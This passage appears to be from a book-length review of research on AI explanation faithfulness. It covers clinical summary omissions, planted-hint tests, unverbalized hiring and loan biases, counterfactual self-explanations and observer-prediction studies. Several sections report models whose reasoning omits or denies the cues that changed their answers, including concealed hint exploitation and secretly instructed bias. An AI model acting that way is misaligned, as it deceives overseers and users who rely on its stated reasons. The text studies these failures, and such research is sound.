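A list of facts is useful only if the checker knows which ones matter. Fox and colleagues had trouble with this too. When two advanced models graded the importance of the same details without detailed criteria, they barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.177. Agreement was higher with a written grading guide, at 0.662, although the models and details also differed between the two comparisons. Like the inconsistent ratings that Trienes and colleagues found, the low agreement without a guide is a reason not to simply ask a model what is important.

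Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, instead used what clinicians had chosen to include in their own narratives. They collected records of 5,000 hospital admissions from before language models were in wide use, each with a clinician's narrative of the stay. GPT-5-mini labelled every sentence in the earlier notes by whether the narrative reflected its content. The researchers then trained a small model to predict these labels. Given a new record, it estimates how likely a clinician would be to include the content of each sentence.

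To check an AI-written summary, the system takes the 100 sentences with the highest estimates and asks a language model whether the summary covers each one. It reports those that the summary doesn't cover:

possible omissions = 100 most important sentences − sentences the summary covers

The trained model predicted the labels only slightly better than GPT-5-mini did when asked directly which content a physician would include. Given one sentence that the clinician used and one that the clinician did not, the trained model ranked the used sentence higher 82.8% of the time, compared with 80.6% for GPT-5-mini. Both figures depend on labels that GPT-5-mini itself produced, which agreed only moderately with those of clinicians.

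A blinded review gives stronger evidence. Two clinicians examined each system's ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which system had found them. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of *OmitEHR*'s candidates clinically meaningful, compared with 33.2% for a system that asked GPT-5-mini to judge importance. When Lin and colleagues counted only omissions that both clinicians confirmed, the figures fell to 28.4% and 6.8%. Clinicians evidently disagree about what a summary should include, but the advantage of learning from their past summaries holds by either count.

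The review shows how often the system's warnings were right, but not how many omissions it missed. Finding those would require clinicians to read the whole record, about 580 sentences per admission. The reviewers also saw a short AI-written explanation of each candidate's context, which may have influenced them. The researchers included no obviously unimportant candidates to test how readily the reviewers would say yes.

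The training data also reflects clinicians' habits. If they usually leave a penicillin allergy out of the narrative because it appears elsewhere in the record, *OmitEHR* would learn to rank the allergy low. It could then fail to flag the omission in a summary that a doctor reads without the rest of the record.

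## Explanations that leave out what changed the answer: planted hints and hiring decisions

A clinician can check a summary for omissions by comparing it with the patient's record, but there is normally no record of what caused a model's answer. In a common form of the counterfactual test, researchers therefore supply a cause by planting a hint in a question. They confirm that the hint changes the model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

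### How a planted hint works

Suppose researchers ask a model which drug is the standard antidote to a paracetamol overdose: (A) naloxone, (B) acetylcysteine, (C) flumazenil or (D) atropine. The model answers B, which is correct. The researchers ask again, but add that a Stanford professor of pharmacology believes the answer is C. The model then answers C. Its reasoning trace contains an argument that flumazenil blocks the receptors involved in the overdose, but no mention of the professor. The professor's opinion is the only difference between the two prompts, so it probably caused the new answer, but nobody could tell that from the trace.

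Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed this procedure with 498 exam questions. For each question, the hints pointed to one wrong option picked at random. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model only if the answer changed and the new answer was the hinted one. A second model then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint:

acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

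If a hint changes 40 answers and 10 of the traces acknowledge it, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. Chance can distort this rate, because a model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes pick the hinted option regardless of the hint. A trace that doesn't mention the hint is then accurate.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which examined explanations that models write before answering. One version reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always (A). Another suggested an answer. On 13 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, these changes to the prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The models often argued for the wrong answers, and their explanations systematically left out the changes that had led to those answers.

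### Reasoning models and newer results

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, mention cues that influenced their answers significantly more often than other models do. But in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models still leave out most of these cues. According to Young, the researchers planted six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer than the ones that acknowledged it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

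Chen and colleagues also examined reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a reward. When correct answers were rewarded, models acknowledged hints somewhat more often, but the improvement levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints more often, it acknowledged them less than 2% of the time. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, there is little reason to expect such training to make models mention the hints.

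Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using the same six types of hint with more explicit wording. Across all the models, the trace acknowledged the hint for 69.7% of the influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not acknowledge hints clearly more often than smaller ones. The table gives the results for five of the hints. The sixth, which moved the hinted option to position A, changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

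| What the prompt claims about the hinted answer | Influenced answers | Traces that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data label on the question lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

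DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time in the first test and 74.8% in the second. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Those changes could also account for much of the gap between the older results and the rates for newer models, so the two tests don't show that acknowledgement rose from 25% to 70% in a year.

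The acknowledgment rate depends heavily on how acknowledgment is defined. Young's second scoring method, which looked first for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted 97.3% of the traces influenced by the professor as acknowledging the hint. The figure of 53.9% comes from a judge that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Apparently many traces mention the professor but present the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

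The table also suggests that acknowledgement depends on how improper a hint looks. The professor's opinion changed more answers than the data label did but was acknowledged less often in the traces. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern is general, an explanation is a better guide to what stood out in the input than to what affected the answer.

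People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Final answers are usually short and leave out most of the working, so the gap can be explained without Young's suggestion that the models suppress what they recognised.

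The most recent large test, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026), examined 15 open models, some with about a trillion parameters or more. The researchers planted information about the user's preferences instead of an answer. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the input reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. This information was either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as an email search. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

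Gema and colleagues counted a trace as acknowledging the preference only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer. They then calculated how often a model adopts a preference without recording this:

unacknowledged adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those traces leave out the decision, the result is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when the same wording appeared in a user message. The difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tools by at most 0.07.

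Some of these answers probably had nothing to acknowledge. Only about half followed the preference, and an answer to a two-sided question can match the user's side by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model had taken a firm position without the information. Chance matches also can't easily explain why the same words had such different effects in a message and in a tool result. A medical AI assistant that retrieves a patient's record through a tool may therefore explain its use of the record less fully than its use of the doctor's own words.

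### Searching for influences nobody planted

A planted hint can reveal only an influence that researchers have thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a system that generates candidate influences automatically. It searches for what they call *unverbalized biases*, features of the input that systematically shift a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite as reasons. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

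The system first sorts the inputs, such as job applications, into ten groups of similar ones. It gives a language model three from each group, without the decisions on them, and the model suggests concepts that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's gender or tone. For each concept, the model also writes instructions for making it more prominent in an application and for removing it. The system uses these instructions to produce two versions of each application. Another model then checks the versions for unintended differences, and this check removed 42% of the candidate concepts.

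Next, the model under test decides on both versions. Only the pairs with different decisions say anything about the concept's influence. If b is the number of applications that succeed only with the concept, c the number that succeed only without it, and n the total number of pairs, then

effect = (b − c) ÷ n

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Suppose 224 of 2,500 loan applications succeed only when the applicant belongs to a minority religion, and 132 succeed only when the applicant doesn't. The effect is (224 − 132) ÷ 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points, and McNemar's statistic is (224 − 132)² ÷ (224 + 132), or about 23.8. If religion made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in a million tests.

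Testing many concepts produces some positive results by luck, so the system divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts. With 50 concepts, each has to reach 0.001. The system also begins with only 20 applications per group and doubles the number at each stage, which lets it stop early when the evidence is strong. But every additional look at the data is another opportunity for a fluke, so the threshold is much stricter at the start:

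threshold = 2(1 − Φ(z ÷ √t))

Here t is the fraction of the applications used so far, z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the final threshold, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. With 50 concepts, z is 3.29. Halfway through, a concept needs a p-value of about 0.000003 or lower, compared with 0.001 at the end. The system also drops any concept with less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Stopping early saves about a third of the cost.

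Finally, the system checks the model's reasoning and discards any concept that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant responses. Merely repeating that an applicant speaks Spanish does not count unless the model treats it as a reason for or against the applicant.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the system on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They tested seven models, all from 2025. This is what the system found:

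| Task | Favoured applicants | Models affected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants, or those with names associated with Black people | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | People proficient in English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
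| Loans | People who write formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Adding a sentence about one applicant's religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The finances were identical in both versions, but the model said in one that the debt-to-income ratio was too high and in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Across all the pairs in which the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

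When Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to secretly favour certain applicants, the system detected 34 of 40 such biases. It also correctly discarded all 40 biases that the model was told to state openly. Karvonen and Marks had also found by hand the effects of gender and race in the same job applications.

The evidence that models are influenced by factors their explanations leave out is stronger than the evidence for any single row in the table. The edits may have changed more than the intended concept, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect which group appears to benefit. About a third of the influences also have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd for results that passed such a strict test.

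xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast shows a problem with the check on the reasoning. It mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its original responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and Arcuschin and colleagues describe it as the most transparent of the seven models. But in loan decisions it tended to note an applicant's background and call it irrelevant, and the system counts that as citing the concept. If the background did affect the decision, such a statement is worse than silence, because it is false.

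Training a model to reason did not clearly help either. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a counterpart without that training, gave similar results on loan applications. The system discarded 97.0% and 97.2% of concepts, respectively, because the models cited them, and it found the same number of unmentioned influences for each. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that reasoning models mention planted cues more often, although everyday influences may behave differently from planted ones.

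### Whether silence is a fault

A model could leave out a cause without concealing it. To conceal a hint's influence, the model would have to represent that influence and then withhold it, and an omission alone can't show that it did so. Arcuschin and colleagues make no claim about intent, since the reasoning misleads anyone who relies on it either way. A model's denial of the influence is somewhat better evidence of a false account. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used a hint while stating that they saw no hints in the question. Even then, the model may have been wrong rather than dishonest, like the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had mattered.

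A model may also not need to write anything down, since it can take in "the professor says C" without working through it in its trace. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, explores this possibility. It calls a trace *strictly* faithful if the trace acknowledges the hint, and faithful in the *relaxed* sense if it either acknowledges the hint or shows every major step of the reasoning. METR made some hints so complicated that models couldn't use them without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such hints, it found only three in which a model might have failed even the relaxed standard.

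That is reassuring about complicated plans, which a model probably has to write out, but less so about selective attention. A model doesn't need written reasoning to give a penicillin allergy too little weight or to treat the same debt more leniently because of an applicant's name. Explanations are therefore most likely to omit the influences that matter most in deciding what goes into a summary.

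A more fundamental objection is that no explanation can list every cause. Sun describes explanations as inherently simplified approximations, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted-hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. They tested three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the answers influenced by a hint had traces that didn't mention it. They then replaced those traces with three dots. In many of their tests this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the traces had contributed to the answers despite leaving out the hint.

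But a trace can contribute to an answer and still mislead. In the invented question about the overdose, the professor's opinion may have led the model to argue for flumazenil, and that argument may then have led it to choose C. The argument doesn't show why the model began arguing for flumazenil, which a doctor would need to know to decide whether to trust the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and asked how likely it was that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. If n responses follow the hint and c of those mention it, the probability is

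1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a professor's hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 traces. The researchers take this as a sign that the explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because the model does mention the hint if it gets enough attempts. However, for a single question, a probability of 0.9 requires only 16 of the 128 traces to mention the hint. Someone who reads one explanation would then learn about the hint one time in eight. More attempts also made little difference when the hint was a data label or a pattern of black squares, so incompleteness of this kind can't account for all the omissions.

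Another possible problem is that the inputs are unusual, since few real questions come with a leaked answer key. Arcuschin and colleagues avoid this by using ordinary differences between applicants, although a language model wrote the edits and two of the three sets of applications were synthetic. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) cites earlier work by Arcuschin and others in which models justified contradictory answers to realistic questions without any planted bias. The models tended towards "yes" or "no" and then found reasons for that answer. For instance, a model might argue that one river is longer than another and later, when the question is reversed, that it is shorter, so at least one of the arguments must be wrong, whatever the model's reason for writing it.

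The reported figures for religion strengthen the objection that some influences may be too small to mention. They imply that about 350 of Claude Sonnet 4's 2,500 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 the other way. The model gave only one response to each version, so many of these changes may be random variation between runs. For any particular applicant, an explanation that doesn't mention religion could be correct. The model also sees only one version of the application, the same limitation that Smith and Miller pointed out for people in psychology experiments.

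Taken together, however, the stated reasons rarely mention religion, even though minority applicants gained about 90 more approvals than they lost. An effect of 3.7 percentage points is small for a single decision but not for a bank that makes thousands of them. To find out whether religion affected the decision on one applicant, researchers could run both versions many times and compare the approval rates, then judge whether the explanation should have mentioned it.

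### Omissions from an answer and from its explanation

In the radiology experiment, GPT-4o's report omitted the pneumothorax, but we can't tell from the report whether the model had registered the danger. Planted hints avoid this problem. If a hint changes a model's answer, it must have affected the model's processing, so the model can't have missed it. We still don't know whether the model had any information about that influence when it wrote its explanation.

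The doctor's question about the allergy is different, because the doctor wants to know why the summary left it out. A faithful explanation would have to name the cause, such as a word limit, the wording of the request or a failure to register the danger, and not just mention the allergy. Models that often leave out a hint they used might also leave out the cause of an omission, but neither the planted-hint experiments nor the hiring experiments test this directly.

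*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer. The researchers inserted an instruction into a model's reasoning to leave out an item the answer would normally include, such as Einstein, along with a reason for leaving it out. The reasons ranged from extreme, such as a hatred of humans, to mild, such as a worry that pseudo-scientific groups had adopted Einstein's name. The researchers then checked whether the model disclosed the reason. The main result, as the title indicates, is that models don't.

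A model might disown the extreme reasons because they conflict with everything else it has learned to say about itself. The mild ones are a fairer comparison with the missing allergy, since a model could easily have written them unprompted. In both cases, however, the cause was text that the model could still refer to when it answered. A model that omits an allergy without writing anything about it has no such text, and would have to rely on whatever traces the omission left in its activations.

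## Whether a model's explanation helps predict what it will do next

An explanation can omit some causes of an answer and still accurately describe part of how a model decides. Suppose a model is given a description of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a total cholesterol of 240. It answers that he has heart disease and gives his blood pressure as the deciding factor. If that explanation is right, the model should give the opposite answer for an otherwise identical man whose blood pressure is low enough. Researchers can test this by describing such a man to the model. They don't need to know whether the patient really has heart disease, because the test compares the explanation only with the model's answers.

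### The smallest change that would alter the answer

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had models explain their answers with *self-generated counterfactuals*, which are altered inputs that, according to the models, would have changed their answers. For the patient above, a model might propose the same man with a blood pressure of 130.

Such a proposal is *valid* if the model does give the other answer when it sees the altered patient in a new conversation, and *minimal* if no smaller change would have been enough. An invalid proposal gives the doctor false information about the model. She learns almost nothing from a valid one that changes far too much, since anyone would expect a different answer for a healthy 30-year-old.

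To measure minimality, the researchers had to know where each model's answers changed. They therefore created all 1,936 possible patients from 11 ages, two sexes, eight blood pressures and 11 cholesterol levels, and recorded the model's answer for every one. They measured the distance between two patients as the average difference across the features, each divided by that feature's range:

distance = (1 ÷ number of features) × Σ (difference ÷ range)

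Blood pressure in this dataset runs from 110 to 180, a range of 70. Suppose the nearest patient who gets the other answer is the same man with a blood pressure of 120. His distance from the original is (20 ÷ 70) ÷ 4, or 0.07. The proposal of 130 is closer, at 0.04, but invalid. The model could instead propose a 30-year-old man with the lowest blood pressure and cholesterol in the dataset. That proposal is valid, but its distance is 0.41, which overshoots the nearest valid patient's distance by 0.34.

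The seven models in the study made both kinds of mistake. When the researchers asked for any change that would alter the answer, 91% to 100% of the proposals on heart disease were valid, meaning they did alter the model's answer, but they overshot by 0.19 to 0.50 on average. OpenAI's o3 had the largest overshoot, and in about a third of cases it chose one of the two most extreme patients in the dataset. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, only 19% to 34% of the proposals were valid. On two similar tasks, predicting incomes and house prices, the share of valid proposals ranged from 10% to 67%.

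The models evidently failed because they tended to propose changes that were too small. If they had aimed at the right point and missed at random, they would have gone too far about as often as they fell short, and at least half of their proposals would have worked. Poor arithmetic can't explain the failures, because the three reasoning models could pick the closest of four houses at least 98% of the time and still mostly failed. Unstable answers don't explain them either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, where 91.4% of its failed proposals failed under all 50 wordings of the question.

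Mayne and colleagues looked for a reason in 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model compared possible changes correctly, but it didn't try to predict its own answer to the altered input. It wrote as if the decisions were made by another model that it couldn't examine. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised the share of valid proposals only from 21% to 23%.

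The results show that these models, all from 2024 and 2025, could not identify where their answers changed. The models may still have been right about which factors mattered. A model that proposes 130 when the answer changes at 120 has the right factor but the wrong amount, and it gets the same validity score as a model that changes something irrelevant.

### Larger models and guided edits

Finding a change that works is easier when the model doesn't have to locate an exact threshold. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one statement followed from another. Each model then made small edits to the text to try to reverse its own label, and labelled the edited version.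 The researchers call the share of successful reversals faithfulness, which is the same measure as validity.

Larger models did much better. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model reversed its label 4% of the time and the largest 89%. For Qwen, the figures were 12% and 87%. Across both tasks, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The improvement was uneven, though, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well on film reviews as the 70-billion-parameter one.

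A model needs less self-knowledge to make these edits than to find the smallest change to a patient's details that would switch its answer. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" makes a review plainly more positive, so the model can make that edit without knowing exactly where its label switches. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, not whether a smaller edit would have worked, because nobody can list every possible review. Their task is more like lowering the patient's blood pressure to 110, which models could also do reliably in the earlier study.

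The researchers also tried a *rationale-guided* prompt, in which the model first listed the words that had led to its label, then changed as few of them as possible. For the heart patient, the model might list blood pressure and age, and leave his cholesterol unchanged. The guided edits looked better. In 15 of 20 combinations of task and model, they stayed closest to the original text, and in 15 they overlapped most with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence.

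The results only partly support Kalyvas and colleagues' conclusion that the guided edits were less faithful. In 13 of the 20 combinations, the guided prompt did worse than a prompt that kept the model's original answer in the conversation. It did better than the plain prompt in 11 combinations and worse in 9. It lowered the success rate of the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, in one case from 94% to 83%, but raised that of the largest Llama model, sometimes only slightly. Restricting a model to a few listed words may also simply make its edits too weak. The safer conclusion is that an edit can look more sensible to people without being more likely to change the model's answer.

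### Giving the explanation to an observer

A model's explanation would be useful to a doctor if it helped her predict how the model will judge similar patients, even if it didn't give the exact blood pressure at which the answer changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help with this kind of prediction, using 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Except in the moral dilemmas, each pair consisted of two existing dataset entries that differed in at most two features. Using existing entries avoided impossible combinations, such as an executive on an entry-level salary.

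The model under test answers the first case and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, sees that case, the answer and the second case, and predicts how the model will answer the second. It then predicts again with the explanation. The researchers compare both predictions with the model's actual answer. Suppose the second patient has a blood pressure of 120. Without the explanation, the observer might expect the same answer because both patients are 60. After reading that blood pressure decided the first case, it might predict that the answer will change.

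The *normalised gain* is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, observers predicted 72.50% of the answers correctly without explanations and 82.05% with them. The normalised gain is 34.7%, which is the gain of 9.55 percentage points divided by the largest possible gain, 27.50 points. In 1,000 predictions, the explanations would reduce errors from 275 to about 180.

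Explanations from all 18 models helped predict what the model would do next, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% when normalised. The table shows ten of the models, with results averaged over five observers. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalised gain | All five observers wrong |
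|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
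| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Model size matters mainly among the smallest models. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose with every increase in size. In the Gemma 3 family, it doubled between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, reaching 36.5%, the highest of any model, and then levelled off. The commercial models showed no clear trend with size, and allowing them more reasoning made little difference.

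For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users helped observers predict the models' behavior more than the reasoning traces did, although in planted-hint tests the trace often mentions influences that the final answer leaves out. The traces were more than five times as long as the explanations, which may have made the deciding factors harder to find.

The favourable result is compatible with the poor results on smallest changes because the prediction test is less demanding. If a model says "Blood pressure decided it", that can help an observer predict its answer for a man with a blood pressure of 120, even if the model would wrongly claim that 130 was low enough to change its answer.

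### What the observers learn

Some of the gain may have little to do with the model's reasons. Without an explanation, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the observer. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues see this as explanations correcting the observers' errors, but an explanation that merely made the first answer sound well founded could have a similar effect. A useful comparison would be an observer told to predict the same answer unless it has a specific reason to expect a change. The two most accurate observers gained only about 5 percentage points, while the other three gained 11 to 12, so a better-informed reader may learn less from explanations.

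Observers can also rely on their own knowledge of the subject. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. On several datasets, these observers agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time when they knew only the task and the category names. The researchers had chosen the texts so that the classifier was wrong on about half of them, which means an observer that always gave the correct category would have scored about 50%. The observers must therefore have shared many of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations changed their predictions little.

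When Poché and colleagues hid the category names, the explanations seemed to matter more, but the best results came from "explanations" that only revealed which hidden category was which. These explanations described classifiers and were not models' accounts of their own answers, so the results don't carry over directly, but they show that a better prediction need not mean the observer has learnt how the model decides.

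The normalised gain partly corrects for this problem by subtracting what observers could predict without the explanation. But an explanation could still help by reminding the observer of a general medical fact, such as that high blood pressure raises the risk of heart disease. That fact would help predict the answers of almost any competent model.

### Another model's explanation for the same answer

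To separate general knowledge from information about a particular model, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer to the same case. Suppose two models both answer that the 60-year-old has heart disease, but one explanation cites his blood pressure and the other cites his age. If explanations contain only general knowledge, the two should be equally useful for predicting what the first model will do next, but if they describe how each model decides, the first model's own explanation should work better.

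In one real example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had only just joined, while Claude's emphasised her low salary for someone of her age and education. In a second version of the case, the employee had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly when they used that model's own explanation, and wrongly when they used the other model's.

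On average, the difference was much smaller. Models' own explanations gave a higher normalised gain in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Borrowed explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what helps an observer would also appear in another capable model's explanation.

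The remaining advantage is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information specific to that model. Mayne and colleagues interpret it as evidence of privileged access, but privileged access means an advantage over outsiders with the same behavioural data, and the outside models in this experiment had no such data. They had explained their own answers without trying to work out how the first model decides. A fairer test would show an outside model the first model's answers for several hundred patients, then have it explain the first model's answer for the 60-year-old.

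The advantage could also have less interesting causes. Most of the models could draw on their own reasoning traces when they wrote their explanations. Gemma 3 had no separate traces and still showed an advantage, though it was the smallest. In some prompts, however, the models wrote the explanation before the answer, so the explanation could have influenced the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues add in a summary of the work that models may have learnt facts about their own behaviour during training, without being able to observe their reasoning about a particular case. Experiments that compare self-reports with a model's activations test more directly whether models can observe their own reasoning.

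### Useful on average, unreliable for one patient

A doctor who wants to understand the answer for one patient can't rely on an average. Even with GPT-5.2's explanations, about 18% of observers' predictions were wrong. The average gain also doesn't show how often explanations made predictions worse. If they corrected 130 predictions in 1,000 and spoiled 35 that had been right, the net improvement would be the same 95.

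Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* (or "egregious unfaithfulness" in their summary) if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate is roughly 5% to 15%, with the smallest models at the top of that range. This is only an approximate measure of harmful explanations, because it includes cases that all five observers might have gotten wrong without the explanation and leaves out explanations that misled only three or four of them.

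Sometimes the explanation is clearly the reason a prediction fails. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation was that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and reversed its choice in the same way. Nobody could have predicted these reversals from the stated principle.

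Random variation in the models' answers doesn't account for most of the remaining errors. The researchers sampled many answers from two of the models and calculated how well an observer would do if it always predicted the model's most likely answer. This observer would reach a normalised gain of 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with the actual 34.9%, and 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B, compared with 35.6%.

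The average also depends heavily on the subject. The normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers would have done better without them. A hospital therefore can't assume that a good average across several subjects applies to the decisions it cares about.

A model's stated confidence helps somewhat to tell good explanations from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations improved predictions by 16.8 percentage points when its stated confidence was high, 8.9 when it was medium and 2.9 when it was low. The other commercial models also showed larger gains at high than at medium confidence, but the smaller open models were inconsistent. Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether the answer itself was right, since across all the models 57% of high-confidence answers were correct, compared with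 68% of low-confidence ones.

The favourable average may not extend to ordinary conversations, where the cause of an answer can be hard to guess. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched for unexpected behaviour mainly in responses to real users' prompts and tested what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 responses when the code called its two inputs "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the code called them "a" and "b". Observers then predicted whether changes of this kind would affect the behaviour. Three tools that read the model's activations did not improve their predictions over reading the conversation alone. The study tested these tools rather than the models' own explanations, but it suggests that such causes are hard to identify.

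A short description of a heart patient contains about a dozen features, most of which are obvious things to mention in an explanation. In a conversation, the model's answer may depend on a variable name or a stray phrase that wouldn't appear in the model's explanation or occur to the reader. A long patient record is more like a conversation than like a short description.

The prediction test also hasn't settled how to interpret explanations for omissions. The main experiments used questions with two possible answers, and Mayne and colleagues regard the extension to free text as an open problem. But a doctor can apply the same idea to a single summary. Suppose the model's explanation for leaving out a penicillin allergy is that it concentrated on the present admission. The doctor could request the summary several times, with and without a sentence in the record saying that the patient is due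 to receive penicillin during that admission. If the explanation is right, the allergy should appear when the sentence is included. If the allergy is still missing, the explanation was at best incomplete. If it appears, the explanation has passed one test, but the added sentence also draws attention to penicillin, so the allergy might have appeared whatever caused the original omission.

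## Comparing self-reports with the model's internal workings

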